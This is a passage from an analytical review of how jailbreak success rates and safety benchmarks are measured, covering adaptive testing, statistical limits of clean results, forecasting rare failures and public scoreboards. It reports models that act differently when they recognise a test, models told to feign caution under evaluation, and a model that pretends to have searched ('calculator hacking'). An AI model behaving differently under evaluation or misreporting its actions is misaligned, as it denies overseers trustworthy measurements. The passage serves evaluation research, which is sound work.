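where P is the chance that the model responds safely. At P = 50%, a request with a discrimination of 2 supplies 4 × 0.25, or 1 unit, and a request with a discrimination of 0.5 supplies about 0.06, so one of the former is worth sixteen of the latter. A request that practically every model refuses supplies almost nothing. An adaptive test sends the most informative request for the current estimate of the model's ability, updates the estimate from the response, and repeats.

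Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on models they had left out when fitting the formula. With about ten adaptively chosen requests, they estimated full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than with ten random ones, and reproduced the full rankings with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. They also built fixed 25-item tests, one for each factor, which reproduced the rankings with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm, compared with 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87 for random items. At 50 items, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks, so a good part of the saving comes from redundancy in the benchmarks rather than from adaptive selection.

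Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the same formula to six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models each, and assumed a single ability per benchmark. On AIR-Bench 2024, rankings based on six adaptively chosen requests out of 5,694 had a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking, against 0.73 for six random requests. On HarmBench, adaptive selection had no advantage, with a correlation of 0.90 for 17 adaptively chosen requests and 0.92 for 17 random ones. The two studies may disagree because they use different measures of success, one mainly the error in each model's score and the other the ranking. They also aren't fully independent, because both came out of the same research training programme.

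Spagliardi and colleagues also report that ability estimates can separate models whose scores are bunched near the maximum. On a set of 1,000 dialogues from Anthropic's red teaming, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The highest estimates may be unreliable, because a score of 99.9% means a single unsafe response, and with one response per request, a rerun could easily produce none or three.

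A shortened test also has the faults of the full version. If HarmBench scores do not predict harm in use, scores on ten well-chosen HarmBench requests will not predict it either.

### Models told to be cautious

Statisticians can use the same formula to detect a model that behaves unusually during a test. A pupil who fails easy sums but solves hard ones, for example, may have copied some answers, even if the overall mark looks normal. To find such patterns, statisticians add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the formula gave to each of the test-taker's responses. If the total is unusually low compared with the one expected at that ability, the pattern of responses is unlikely.

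Fonseca Rivera and colleagues deliberately created suspicious patterns by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They gave this instruction for all of the HarmBench requests in the test, only for those in the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the threshold so that it would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

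| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged by the pattern of responses |
|---|---|
| Its weakest category only | 28 of 31 |
| After a trigger phrase only | 29 of 30 |
| Everywhere | 11 of 31 |

A model that is cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary model with a higher ability, so checking its pattern of responses rarely detects the caution. Comparing its ability with an earlier estimate works better. With 40 requests, this comparison flagged 84% of the runs with caution everywhere, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of runs of every kind. However, the earlier estimate must reflect the model's normal behaviour. The models tested were also following a simple instruction, and a model that had learned to recognise tests might vary its responses less conspicuously.

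The team also tried to identify models behind an API from their responses. A 40-item test could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. The other 41 pairs had matching abilities but still differed on at least 284 individual items. The team then collected 500 new responses from each of 16 endpoints, matched them to stored responses, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. Two further catalogue entries appeared to be the same model under different names.

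This is good evidence for stability in the weakest sense, since the matching worked only if a model's responses repeated fairly closely. On Do-Not-Answer, the typical endpoint's results differed from its earlier ones on 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA the figure was 25%, because small changes of wording could move an answer across the grader's cutoff. One endpoint's TruthfulQA results differed from those of two months before on 33.6% of items, and the team concluded that the model behind it had changed. They compared the 33.6% with an expected 2.0%, but their conclusion looks much less certain when the typical figure is 25%.

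### Searched attacks and conversations

Nobody appears to have applied item response theory to results from automated searches or complete conversations. One obstacle is that the method requires testing different models on the same items, and an automated search generates new prompts for each model.

Helm and colleagues took 2,622 conversations from the MultiBreak collection, sent only the last message of each to 79 models, and fitted a Rasch model to the results. When they used it to predict a new model's full success rate from its results on five messages, the average error was 12.5 percentage points. They also tried a method that converts models' responses to the same messages into lists of numbers, places models with similar responses close together on a map, and predicts a new model's success rate from those near it. Combining this method with the Rasch model and the new model's success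 rate on the five messages reduced the average error to 10.8 points.

Harmless messages worked about as well for the map as a typical category of harmful ones. The way a model generally responds therefore carries information about its vulnerability, which is hard to explain if success rates are only artefacts of the attack. But the experiment left out the earlier turns, and Helm and colleagues accept that the last message of an attack may not have the same effect alone as the full attack.

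Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, did use searched and multi-turn attacks. They paired attacking models with 29 targets, in more than 600 combinations, and ran PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a persuasion attack on 50 HarmBench requests with up to 25 attempts each. For each pair they kept the success rate, r, of the best attack. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice examination, and converted the scores to log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)). The gap is the attacker's value minus the target's. Their median line across targets is

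ln(r / (1 − r)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

This curve has the same S-shape as the two-parameter formula, with the attacker's capability in place of difficulty. It predicts a success rate of 31% when attacker and target are equally capable, 7% when the attacker is one unit weaker, and 72% when it is one unit stronger. Attacks found by search can thus give orderly results across many models, but the success rate describes a pair of attacker and target, so the same target looks safe or unsafe depending on the attacker.

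Four early Llama models, including the Llama 2 models often used in jailbreak research, were far harder to break than their capability predicted. Safety training can evidently have a large effect that is independent of capability. For the other targets, the effects of safety training and capability are hard to separate, because more capable models also tend to be newer and to have had more safety training.

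### Dividing up the variation

Generalizability theory, a relative of item response theory, asks how much of the variation in scores comes from the thing under test and how much from the conditions. It summarises the answer as

G = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance)

A G near 1 means that another set of test conditions would probably rank the models in the same order.

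Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) come closest to such an analysis for attacks that search for a successful prompt, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They adapted five real sets of instructions for red teamers to three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. An attacking model followed each version and refined its prompts with PAIR, making 22,500 attacks in total on five open models. A typical difference between target models multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, which would raise a success rate of 17% to about 21%. A typical difference between kinds of harm multiplied the odds by 1.24, and between sets of instructions by 1.16. Choosing another kind of harm therefore changed the result nearly as much as choosing another model. All the factors in the analysis together explained only about 10% of the variation in whether an individual attack succeeded. However,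 the targets were three Mistral and two GLM models, and a wider range of models would probably have differed more.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) calculated G for six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, flattery and unnecessary refusal, but not jailbreaks. G was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the overall score could be worthless or very good, and six models are too few to tell which. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding items cannot make up for a lack of systems, because the estimate of variance between systems has only as many degrees of freedom as the number of systems minus one. It also explains that a design with one run per item can't separate random noise from real interactions between a model and an item. The eight-benchmark study has this weakness.

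Other analyses disagree about the largest source of variation in scores, partly because they analyze variation in different things. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), the model under test accounted for more variation than the model that questioned it or the one that graded it, even among models with similar safety training. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the choice of grader was the largest source on a safety benchmark from MLCommons, but that analysis covered how graders rated given responses, not how models differed.

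### Attacks that transfer

Correlated scores can't show what makes a model vulnerable. Angell and colleagues examined the internals of 20 open models to learn when an attack prompt that works on one model will also work on another. They used the repeated trials described earlier.

They first measured how similarly two models represent harmless text. They gave each model 10,000 ordinary instructions and recorded its internal activity as a long list of numbers, taken about four-fifths of the way through its layers. Within each model, they linked every instruction to the 100 others with the most similar activity. The similarity of two models is the number of links found in both divided by the number found in either.

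They then checked how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed in at least one of ten responses from the other model. The prediction was never poor between models with very similar representations, but it ranged from poor to good between dissimilar ones. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, it improved fairly steadily with similarity. *One Leak Away* reached a compatible result in 2025 experiments on models adapted from a common ancestor. The ancestor's internal activity predicted with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would transfer.

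Angell and colleagues tested whether making two models more similar causes jailbreaks to transfer better between them. They trained one model to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in 5,120 of the imitator's own refusals to preserve its safeguards. They did this with three pairs of models from different developers. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, prompts that worked well on the imitator then succeeded more often on the model it had imitated, although the imitator had not been trained on that model's responses to harmful requests. New attacks developed on the imitator also transferred better.

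The experiment may be flawed because it counts only prompts that score above a cutoff on the imitator, and the added refusals may have made the imitator harder to break. If so, fewer but stronger prompts would have passed the cutoff, and stronger prompts transfer better anyway. This flaw can't explain the original pattern across 20 models, which involved no extra training. Together, the results make it likely that jailbreaks exploit real features of how models represent text. But models with similar representations share that weakness, so a high success rate may reflect the whole group as much as the model tested.

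## What a test result implies about harm in use

People usually quote an attack success rate because they want to know how much harm a model will do after release. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs sets three requirements for inferring this from a test. The test must have enough trials to reveal failures as rare as the ones that matter, its prompts must resemble those the model will receive in use, and good results must carry over to prompts outside the test. A test with a million prompts unlike those in use meets only the first requirement.

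### What a test with no failures can rule out

Suppose a model gives a harmful response to a share p of some large population of prompts, and a tester draws n of them at random and collects one response to each. The chance that none of the responses is harmful is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

If a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.57%, or one in 174. At that failure rate, a model would have a 5% chance of passing every prompt. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)^520 = 0.05, where p is the failure rate, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520), or about 0.0057. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n, where n is the number of prompts.

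The same formula gives the chance that a model with a known fault passes the test. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts passes all 520 with probability 0.999^520, or 59%. To keep that probability below 5%, the tester needs at least ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) prompts, which rounds up to 2,995. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Chance of passing 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to hold that chance below 5% |
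|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind about whether a model fails at rate p or at half that rate. A clean result on n prompts is more likely under the lower rate, by a factor of ((1 − p/2) / (1 − p))^n. With 520 prompts and p at 1%, that factor is about 14, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely should now think the lower one about 14 times as likely as the higher. With p at 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3, so the same result is almost no evidence about rare failures, even though it is strong evidence about common ones.

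The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, Kaur's rule requires evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean prompts when p is 1%, but 92,097 when p is 0.01%. For failures rarer than about one in 72,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not shift the odds by a factor of two. For harms that rare, Kaur advises developers to rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building ever larger benchmarks.

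The paper also defends benchmarks, arguing that for common harms a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 prompts, this applies to harms that occur at a rate above about 0.13%. If the true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a tester should expect about five failures at the higher rate and about three at the lower, so a test with only one failure favours the lower rate, as a clean result would. One failure is still enough to prove that the model can produce that output.

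These limits apply only to failures that the grader flags. If the grader catches only half of the harmful responses, a run of 520 prompts with no flagged failures puts an upper limit of about 1.1% on the true failure rate, instead of 0.57%. Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting a limit for one. A tester needs 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% in an old model to 0.5% in a new one. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%.

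### Why 520 prompts may count as 150

The formula treats every prompt as an independent trial, but near-duplicates, like those that Golchin and Wetter found in AdvBench, add little information. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a cluster of similar prompts, and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by DEFF. With clusters of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, DEFF is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. The upper limit on the success rate after a test with no successes then rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. With clusters of 25 and the same correlation, the effective sample size is about 153 and the limit is about 1.9%.

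Kaur cautions that putting the effective sample size into the formula is only an approximation, and recommends statistical models that represent the clusters directly. A clean test also provides no information about ρ, because every result is the same, so the tester has to take ρ from another test or assume a cautious value.

Several responses to one prompt also form a cluster. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 described a test with 328 prompts and five sampled responses to each, and counted four prompts as failures. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that cause a failure. The share of the 1,640 responses that were harmful would be closer to what users experience, because users receive individual responses, but the report doesn't include enough information to calculate it.

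### Attacks that break safe and unsafe models alike

If an expert runs an adaptive attack of 100 prompts, basing each on the last reply, the whole attack is one trial. A second trial means starting again with another person or another seed. Treating the 100 prompts as independent trials would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

Let q₁ be the chance that such a campaign breaks a model whose risk is unacceptable, and q₀ the chance that it breaks a model whose risk is acceptable. When a campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable grow by a factor of

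(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)

The table applies this to Kaur's illustrative figures, starting from even odds.

| q₁ | q₀ | Odds of "acceptable" after one failed campaign | After five failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.5 to 1 | 7.6 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

In every row, the attack succeeds on unacceptable models 90% of the time. In the top row, one failed campaign is about as strong evidence that a model is acceptable as 4,400 prompts without a failure on a fixed benchmark that has to distinguish a 0.1% failure rate from 0.05%. Five failed campaigns in the middle row are weaker evidence than one in the top row. In the bottom row, the attack succeeds equally often on both kinds of model, so its result doesn't help distinguish them.

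A successful attack multiplies the odds of "unacceptable" by q₁/q₀, which is 9 in the top row and only 1.06 in the middle one. A model that an attack breaks 85% of the time can still be acceptable if the answers are of little use to an attacker, or if the company catches most of the people who try. Because the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues beat most defences, they may be poor at showing which of two products will cause more harm.

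Testers can estimate q₁ by running the attack on a reference model they know is weak. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often the attack succeeds on them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

### How closely test prompts resemble real ones

A test that finds no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for prompts like those in the test. A model that refuses every harmful request in English but answers every one in Welsh would pass an English-only test of any length.

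Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, first by their words and then by their meaning, using a neural network. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning, but only 0.057 and 0.055 to the real queries. Two collections about different subjects will usually show such a gap, so the finding mainly confirms that most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. Another of Kaur's measures put the two benchmarks about as far from each other as from the real queries, which fits poorly with the paper's description of them as samples from one narrow region.

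Kaur acknowledges that the main limit of the comparison is that ordinary traffic differs from attack traffic. A benchmark of harmful requests could be unlike ordinary use and still resemble what attackers send, as its designers intend. Checking this would take a large collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of no public one and thinks building one should come before enlarging the existing benchmarks.

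Developers have records of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to test whether OpenAI could predict how often its GPT-5 models would misbehave after release. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next response. A grading model counted the failures in these responses and, after release, in real conversations with the new model.

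In the 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 12 times (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses "challenging prompts" (real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave), was right seven times (54%).

| Change of model and kind of content | Real failures per 100,000 responses | Simulated failures per 100,000 responses | Unsafe responses to challenging prompts |
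|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 | 6.6% → 3.9% |

On violent wrongdoing, the test score from the challenging prompts got worse while the product got better. Three of the six wrong predictions from these prompts concerned extremism, where the test found no failures in any model and so couldn't detect a change. Kaur describes this weakness of clean results. Both methods were wrong about sexual content.

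The simulation predicted the rates themselves less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. The study covers one company's chat product and mostly ordinary users. It shows that a score on deliberately hard prompts can be a poor guide to how often a product fails, but it doesn't test whether attack success rates predict the results of real attacks.

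### Whether a good result carries over to other wordings

Even a test drawn from real traffic contains only some of the ways people could ask for the same thing. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording matters for failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests. They had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to craft an attack, and estimated the chance of a harmful response to each wording. The chance often differed by several orders of magnitude between wordings of the same request. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful response was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase.

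The highest of 25 estimates will be somewhat too high if the estimates are noisy. But when the researchers sampled responses to the riskiest paraphrases directly, harmful responses did appear sooner. A tester who used only the original wording could sample thousands of responses without seeing a failure that a user might trigger by chance. Kaur recommends that developers report how consistent results are across paraphrases, and how much higher the success rate is for kinds of attack they hadn't seen before.

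### From a success rate to a number of harmful answers

Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million requests a day, one request in 100,000 is hostile, and an attack succeeds 1% of the time. The expected number of harmful answers is

100,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.01 = 10 a day

The success rate is only one of the three numbers in the calculation, which also assumes that everyone gives up after one attempt. The table varies the assumptions but keeps hostile requests at 1,000 a day.

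| Assumptions | Harmful answers a day |
|---|---|
| 1% success, one attempt per request | 10 |
| Up to 20 attempts, but the same ten requests always succeed and the others never do | 10 |
| Up to 20 attempts, each with a 1% chance for every request | 182 |
| The same, but the company closes the account after one failed attempt in five | 48 |
| 2% success per attempt, and the company closes the account after half of the failed attempts | 39 |

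The first three rows describe products with the same one-attempt success rate, but the number of harmful answers ranges from 10 to 182. Closing accounts helps because most attempts fail, and each failure is a chance to catch the attacker. In the fourth row, a person whose attempt fails has an 80% chance of being able to try again, so few people reach their twentieth attempt. The product in the last row has twice the one-attempt success rate of the one above it, but it gives fewer harmful answers because the company closes accounts faster. If banned users can easily open new accounts, most of the benefit of closing accounts disappears.

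A harmful answer also doesn't always lead to harm. If only one answer in ten tells the attacker something useful that they couldn't easily have found elsewhere, about five of the 48 answers in the fourth row matter. An attack success rate would also count five phishing emails the same as five workable plans for a biological weapon, even though the plans could do far more harm.

The share of hostile requests is probably the hardest number to find, and no test of the model can measure it. It may also depend on the success rate, since people who want harmful answers will move to the product that gives them. If the chatbot also gives a harmful answer to one ordinary request in 10 million, that adds another ten harmful answers a day, as many as all the attacks in the first row produce.

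Real figures suggest that the hypothetical total is too low, at least for milder harms. Williams and colleagues found 11.4 responses per 100,000 that helped with non-violent wrongdoing in GPT-5.4's real traffic. At 100 million responses a day, that rate would produce about 11,400 such responses daily. Their grader didn't separate serious help from trivial help, so most of these responses may have done little damage.

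### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A developer can't run 100 million prompts before every release, so several groups have tried to predict rare failures from small tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each prompt in a small set is to produce the bad output, even if that chance is tiny. They then track how the highest chance grows as the set gets larger, and extend that trend to much larger sets.

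The trend is a power law. If p is the highest chance of a harmful response likely to turn up among n prompts, then −ln(p) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then −ln(p) has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third, it reaches 6.1 at 10,000 prompts and 4.1 at 100,000, which are chances of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts, with one response to each, would probably have produced no harmful responses.

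The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, tested this forecasting method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to predict how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of tests of the riskiest prompt, using 100 to 1,000 prompts, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

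However, the average error in the wider set was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72% refers to the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of the experiments measured the chance of one particular sentence, because a computer can calculate that without sampling. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole responses and searched them for a keyword, the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 1.5.

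Nobody has checked the method's larger extrapolations against actual results. The test and deployment prompts in these experiments also came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their prompts in response to the model, or users who find new uses for it. The method can therefore help meet the requirement for enough trials, but it assumes that the test already resembles use.

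Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed to estimate how often a prompt produces a harmful response. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful responses more often, and sampled from this unsafe version. They weighted each harmful response by how much less likely the original model was to write it, so a response that was 1,000 times less likely counted as one thousandth of a failure. The sum of these weights, divided by the total number of samples, estimates the original model's failure rate. With 500 samples, they could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including a failure. The method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial products.

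They also sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 plain harmful requests, which shows how much a single greedy response can miss:

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The first three models look about equally safe in the middle column and very different in the last. Grading errors may account for some of the difference. If a grader wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, those errors alone would produce a figure of about 63%. The error rate on Olmo's responses must have been well below one in 10,000, but it could have been higher for the other models.

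These researchers also used some of the paraphrases to predict the worst risk among the rest, and the predictions were accurate. The test was fairly easy, though. They divided the paraphrases at random, so most requests probably had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk of requests on new subjects would be harder.

Other forecasts cover more attempts at the same requests. Feng and colleagues also used their formula, described earlier, to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of the requests. Using data from 200 attempts per request, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

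Two later studies are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues applied the method to their own attacks and had to add a group of requests that never succeed. The resulting curve did not match even the success rate they had measured, so they declined to predict beyond 100 attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success rates under repeated attempts do not follow a fixed power law. With only 400 requests, the shape of the curve at large numbers of attempts depended on the few hardest requests.

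Some failures are too rare for tests to catch reliably. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

### Models that recognise a test

These calculations all assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use, but models can often tell the two apart. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For each kind of traditional test, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. When the researchers used real conversations to simulate deployment, the share labelled as tests was close to that for real use.

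That experiment measured what the model can detect when asked. In the alignment tests themselves, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. None of these tests was a standard jailbreak benchmark. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that the internal activity of each distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts better than chance.

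Recognition matters if it changes the response. Let w be the share of prompts that a model recognises as tests, a the attack success rate on those prompts, and b the rate on the others. The overall rate is

w × a + (1 − w) × b

Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time when the model takes a prompt for a test and 5% of the time when it takes the prompt for real use. If the model recognises 99% of test prompts and wrongly takes 5% of real ones for tests, the success rate is 1.04% in the test and 4.8% in use. Adding more prompts of the same kind would only measure the 1.04% more precisely. Kaur makes the related point that if a model settles on one way of behaving once it recognises a test, all of its responses depend on that one decision, so they provide much less information than independent trials would.

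The evidence on whether a is lower than b is mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that some models try to pass the test, while others comply more readily with harmful prompts because nothing real seems to be at stake. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described the prompt as a test of instruction-following than when it described the prompt as a test of its boundaries. A jailbreak test could therefore overstate or understate the success rate in use.

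To find out whether a model behaves well only because it notices it is being tested, researchers often suppress its internal signs of recognition and check whether it refuses less. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found 5,000 neurons in the model QwQ-32B that behaved differently when it wrote about being tested. When they held these neurons at their usual level for other text, the model almost stopped mentioning tests and refused fewer harmful requests. But the written remarks about testing explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop occurred because the same neurons also contribute directly to refusing. A fall in refusals after such an intervention is therefore weak evidence that the model had been behaving well only because it noticed the test.

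*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. A model might still recognise a test without writing anything about it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that claims based on safety benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

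*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. For jailbreaks, recognition may be a smaller problem than the gap between 99% and 5% suggests. The 5% comes from ordinary conversations, but a real attacker who pastes in a published jailbreak sends the model a prompt that looks much like a test. A model that is more cautious with such prompts will also be more cautious with that attacker, but not with one who writes like an ordinary user.

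## How public scoreboards and developers' reports use the rates

People who buy or regulate AI products rarely run jailbreak tests themselves. They rely on developers' reports and on public scoreboards, which combine the results of many attacks into one number per model. Several new scoreboards appeared in the second half of 2026, and many of the organisations behind them also sell AI security or testing.

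### The chance of a break in one attempt

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models on each of two tests, which use jailbreaks to seek help with chemical and biological weapons. The attacks include single messages and longer conversations. Gray Swan, an AI security company, reports the "chance of a break within one attempt", so lower numbers are better. Three models had these results in November 2026:

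| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests, but the two GPT models are close. A tester would need about 3,500 independent attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1.4% and 2.3%.

A one-attempt rate also doesn't measure how often a persistent attacker would succeed. With 50 attempts per request, an attacker could break GPT-6.2 Astra on anywhere from 1.4% to about 51% of the chemical requests, depending on how the successes are spread across them.

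Gray Swan collects its attacks from public contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prize money for the latest version. In the November contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, of which 157,308 (2.8%) produced a break. Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, so a ten-message conversation that ends in a break has a rate of 10%. Only 1,179 participants (26%) produced any breaks, and they averaged about 133 each. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many unsuccessful people join and how long the successful ones keep going. Still, the models' rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and with so many messages, that gap is far too large to be due to chance.

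Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, calls Gray Swan's tracker independent. Gray Swan has published an independence policy, but it also makes Cygnet, the commercial defence that human testers often broke in the 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues. The tracker's change log lists a result for a Nemotron model with the label "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company appears to be scoring its own product. Gray Swan keeps the test items private, which involves the same trade-off as MLCommons' secret attacks.

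### The price of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that also tests models for developers, reports a price instead of a rate. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak (at least 75% success in one area). A price has the advantage of including the attacker's effort, which readers may overlook when it is only a condition attached to a rate.

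The testers started with 67 known techniques. Software combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more. The testers tried each attack on eight requests per area, reran the promising ones on 24 others, and ran those that passed this second round on all 72. None of the attacks changed in response to the model's replies.

| Universal jailbreaks found | 1,000 random attacks | 500 expert attacks |
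|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's choices made universal jailbreaks more than ten times as common, but they didn't change the order of the models. FAR.AI then calculated the price from the random attacks:

cost = price per query × queries per attack × attacks tried × redundancy

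In this calculation, the attacker first tests each attack on eight requests and drops it if it succeeds on fewer than four. Attacks that pass are tested on 95 more requests, for a total of 103. Suppose a query costs 2 cents, one attack in ten passes the first test, and one in 50 is universal. The average attack then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries, or 35 cents. The attacker expects to try 50 attacks, which costs $17.50. The redundancy factor raises this cost if the universal jailbreaks are near-copies of one another, because a model with one weakness is harder to break than a model with ten separate ones.

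The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends strongly on the assumptions. When FAR.AI varied the length of the first test from zero to 30 requests, Grok 4.5's median cost across the five areas ranged from $122 to $925, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from $285 to about $3,300. Grok was cheaper to break at every setting, so the ranking is much better supported than either cost estimate. The estimate would also halve if a developer halved its price per query, even with no change in the safeguards.

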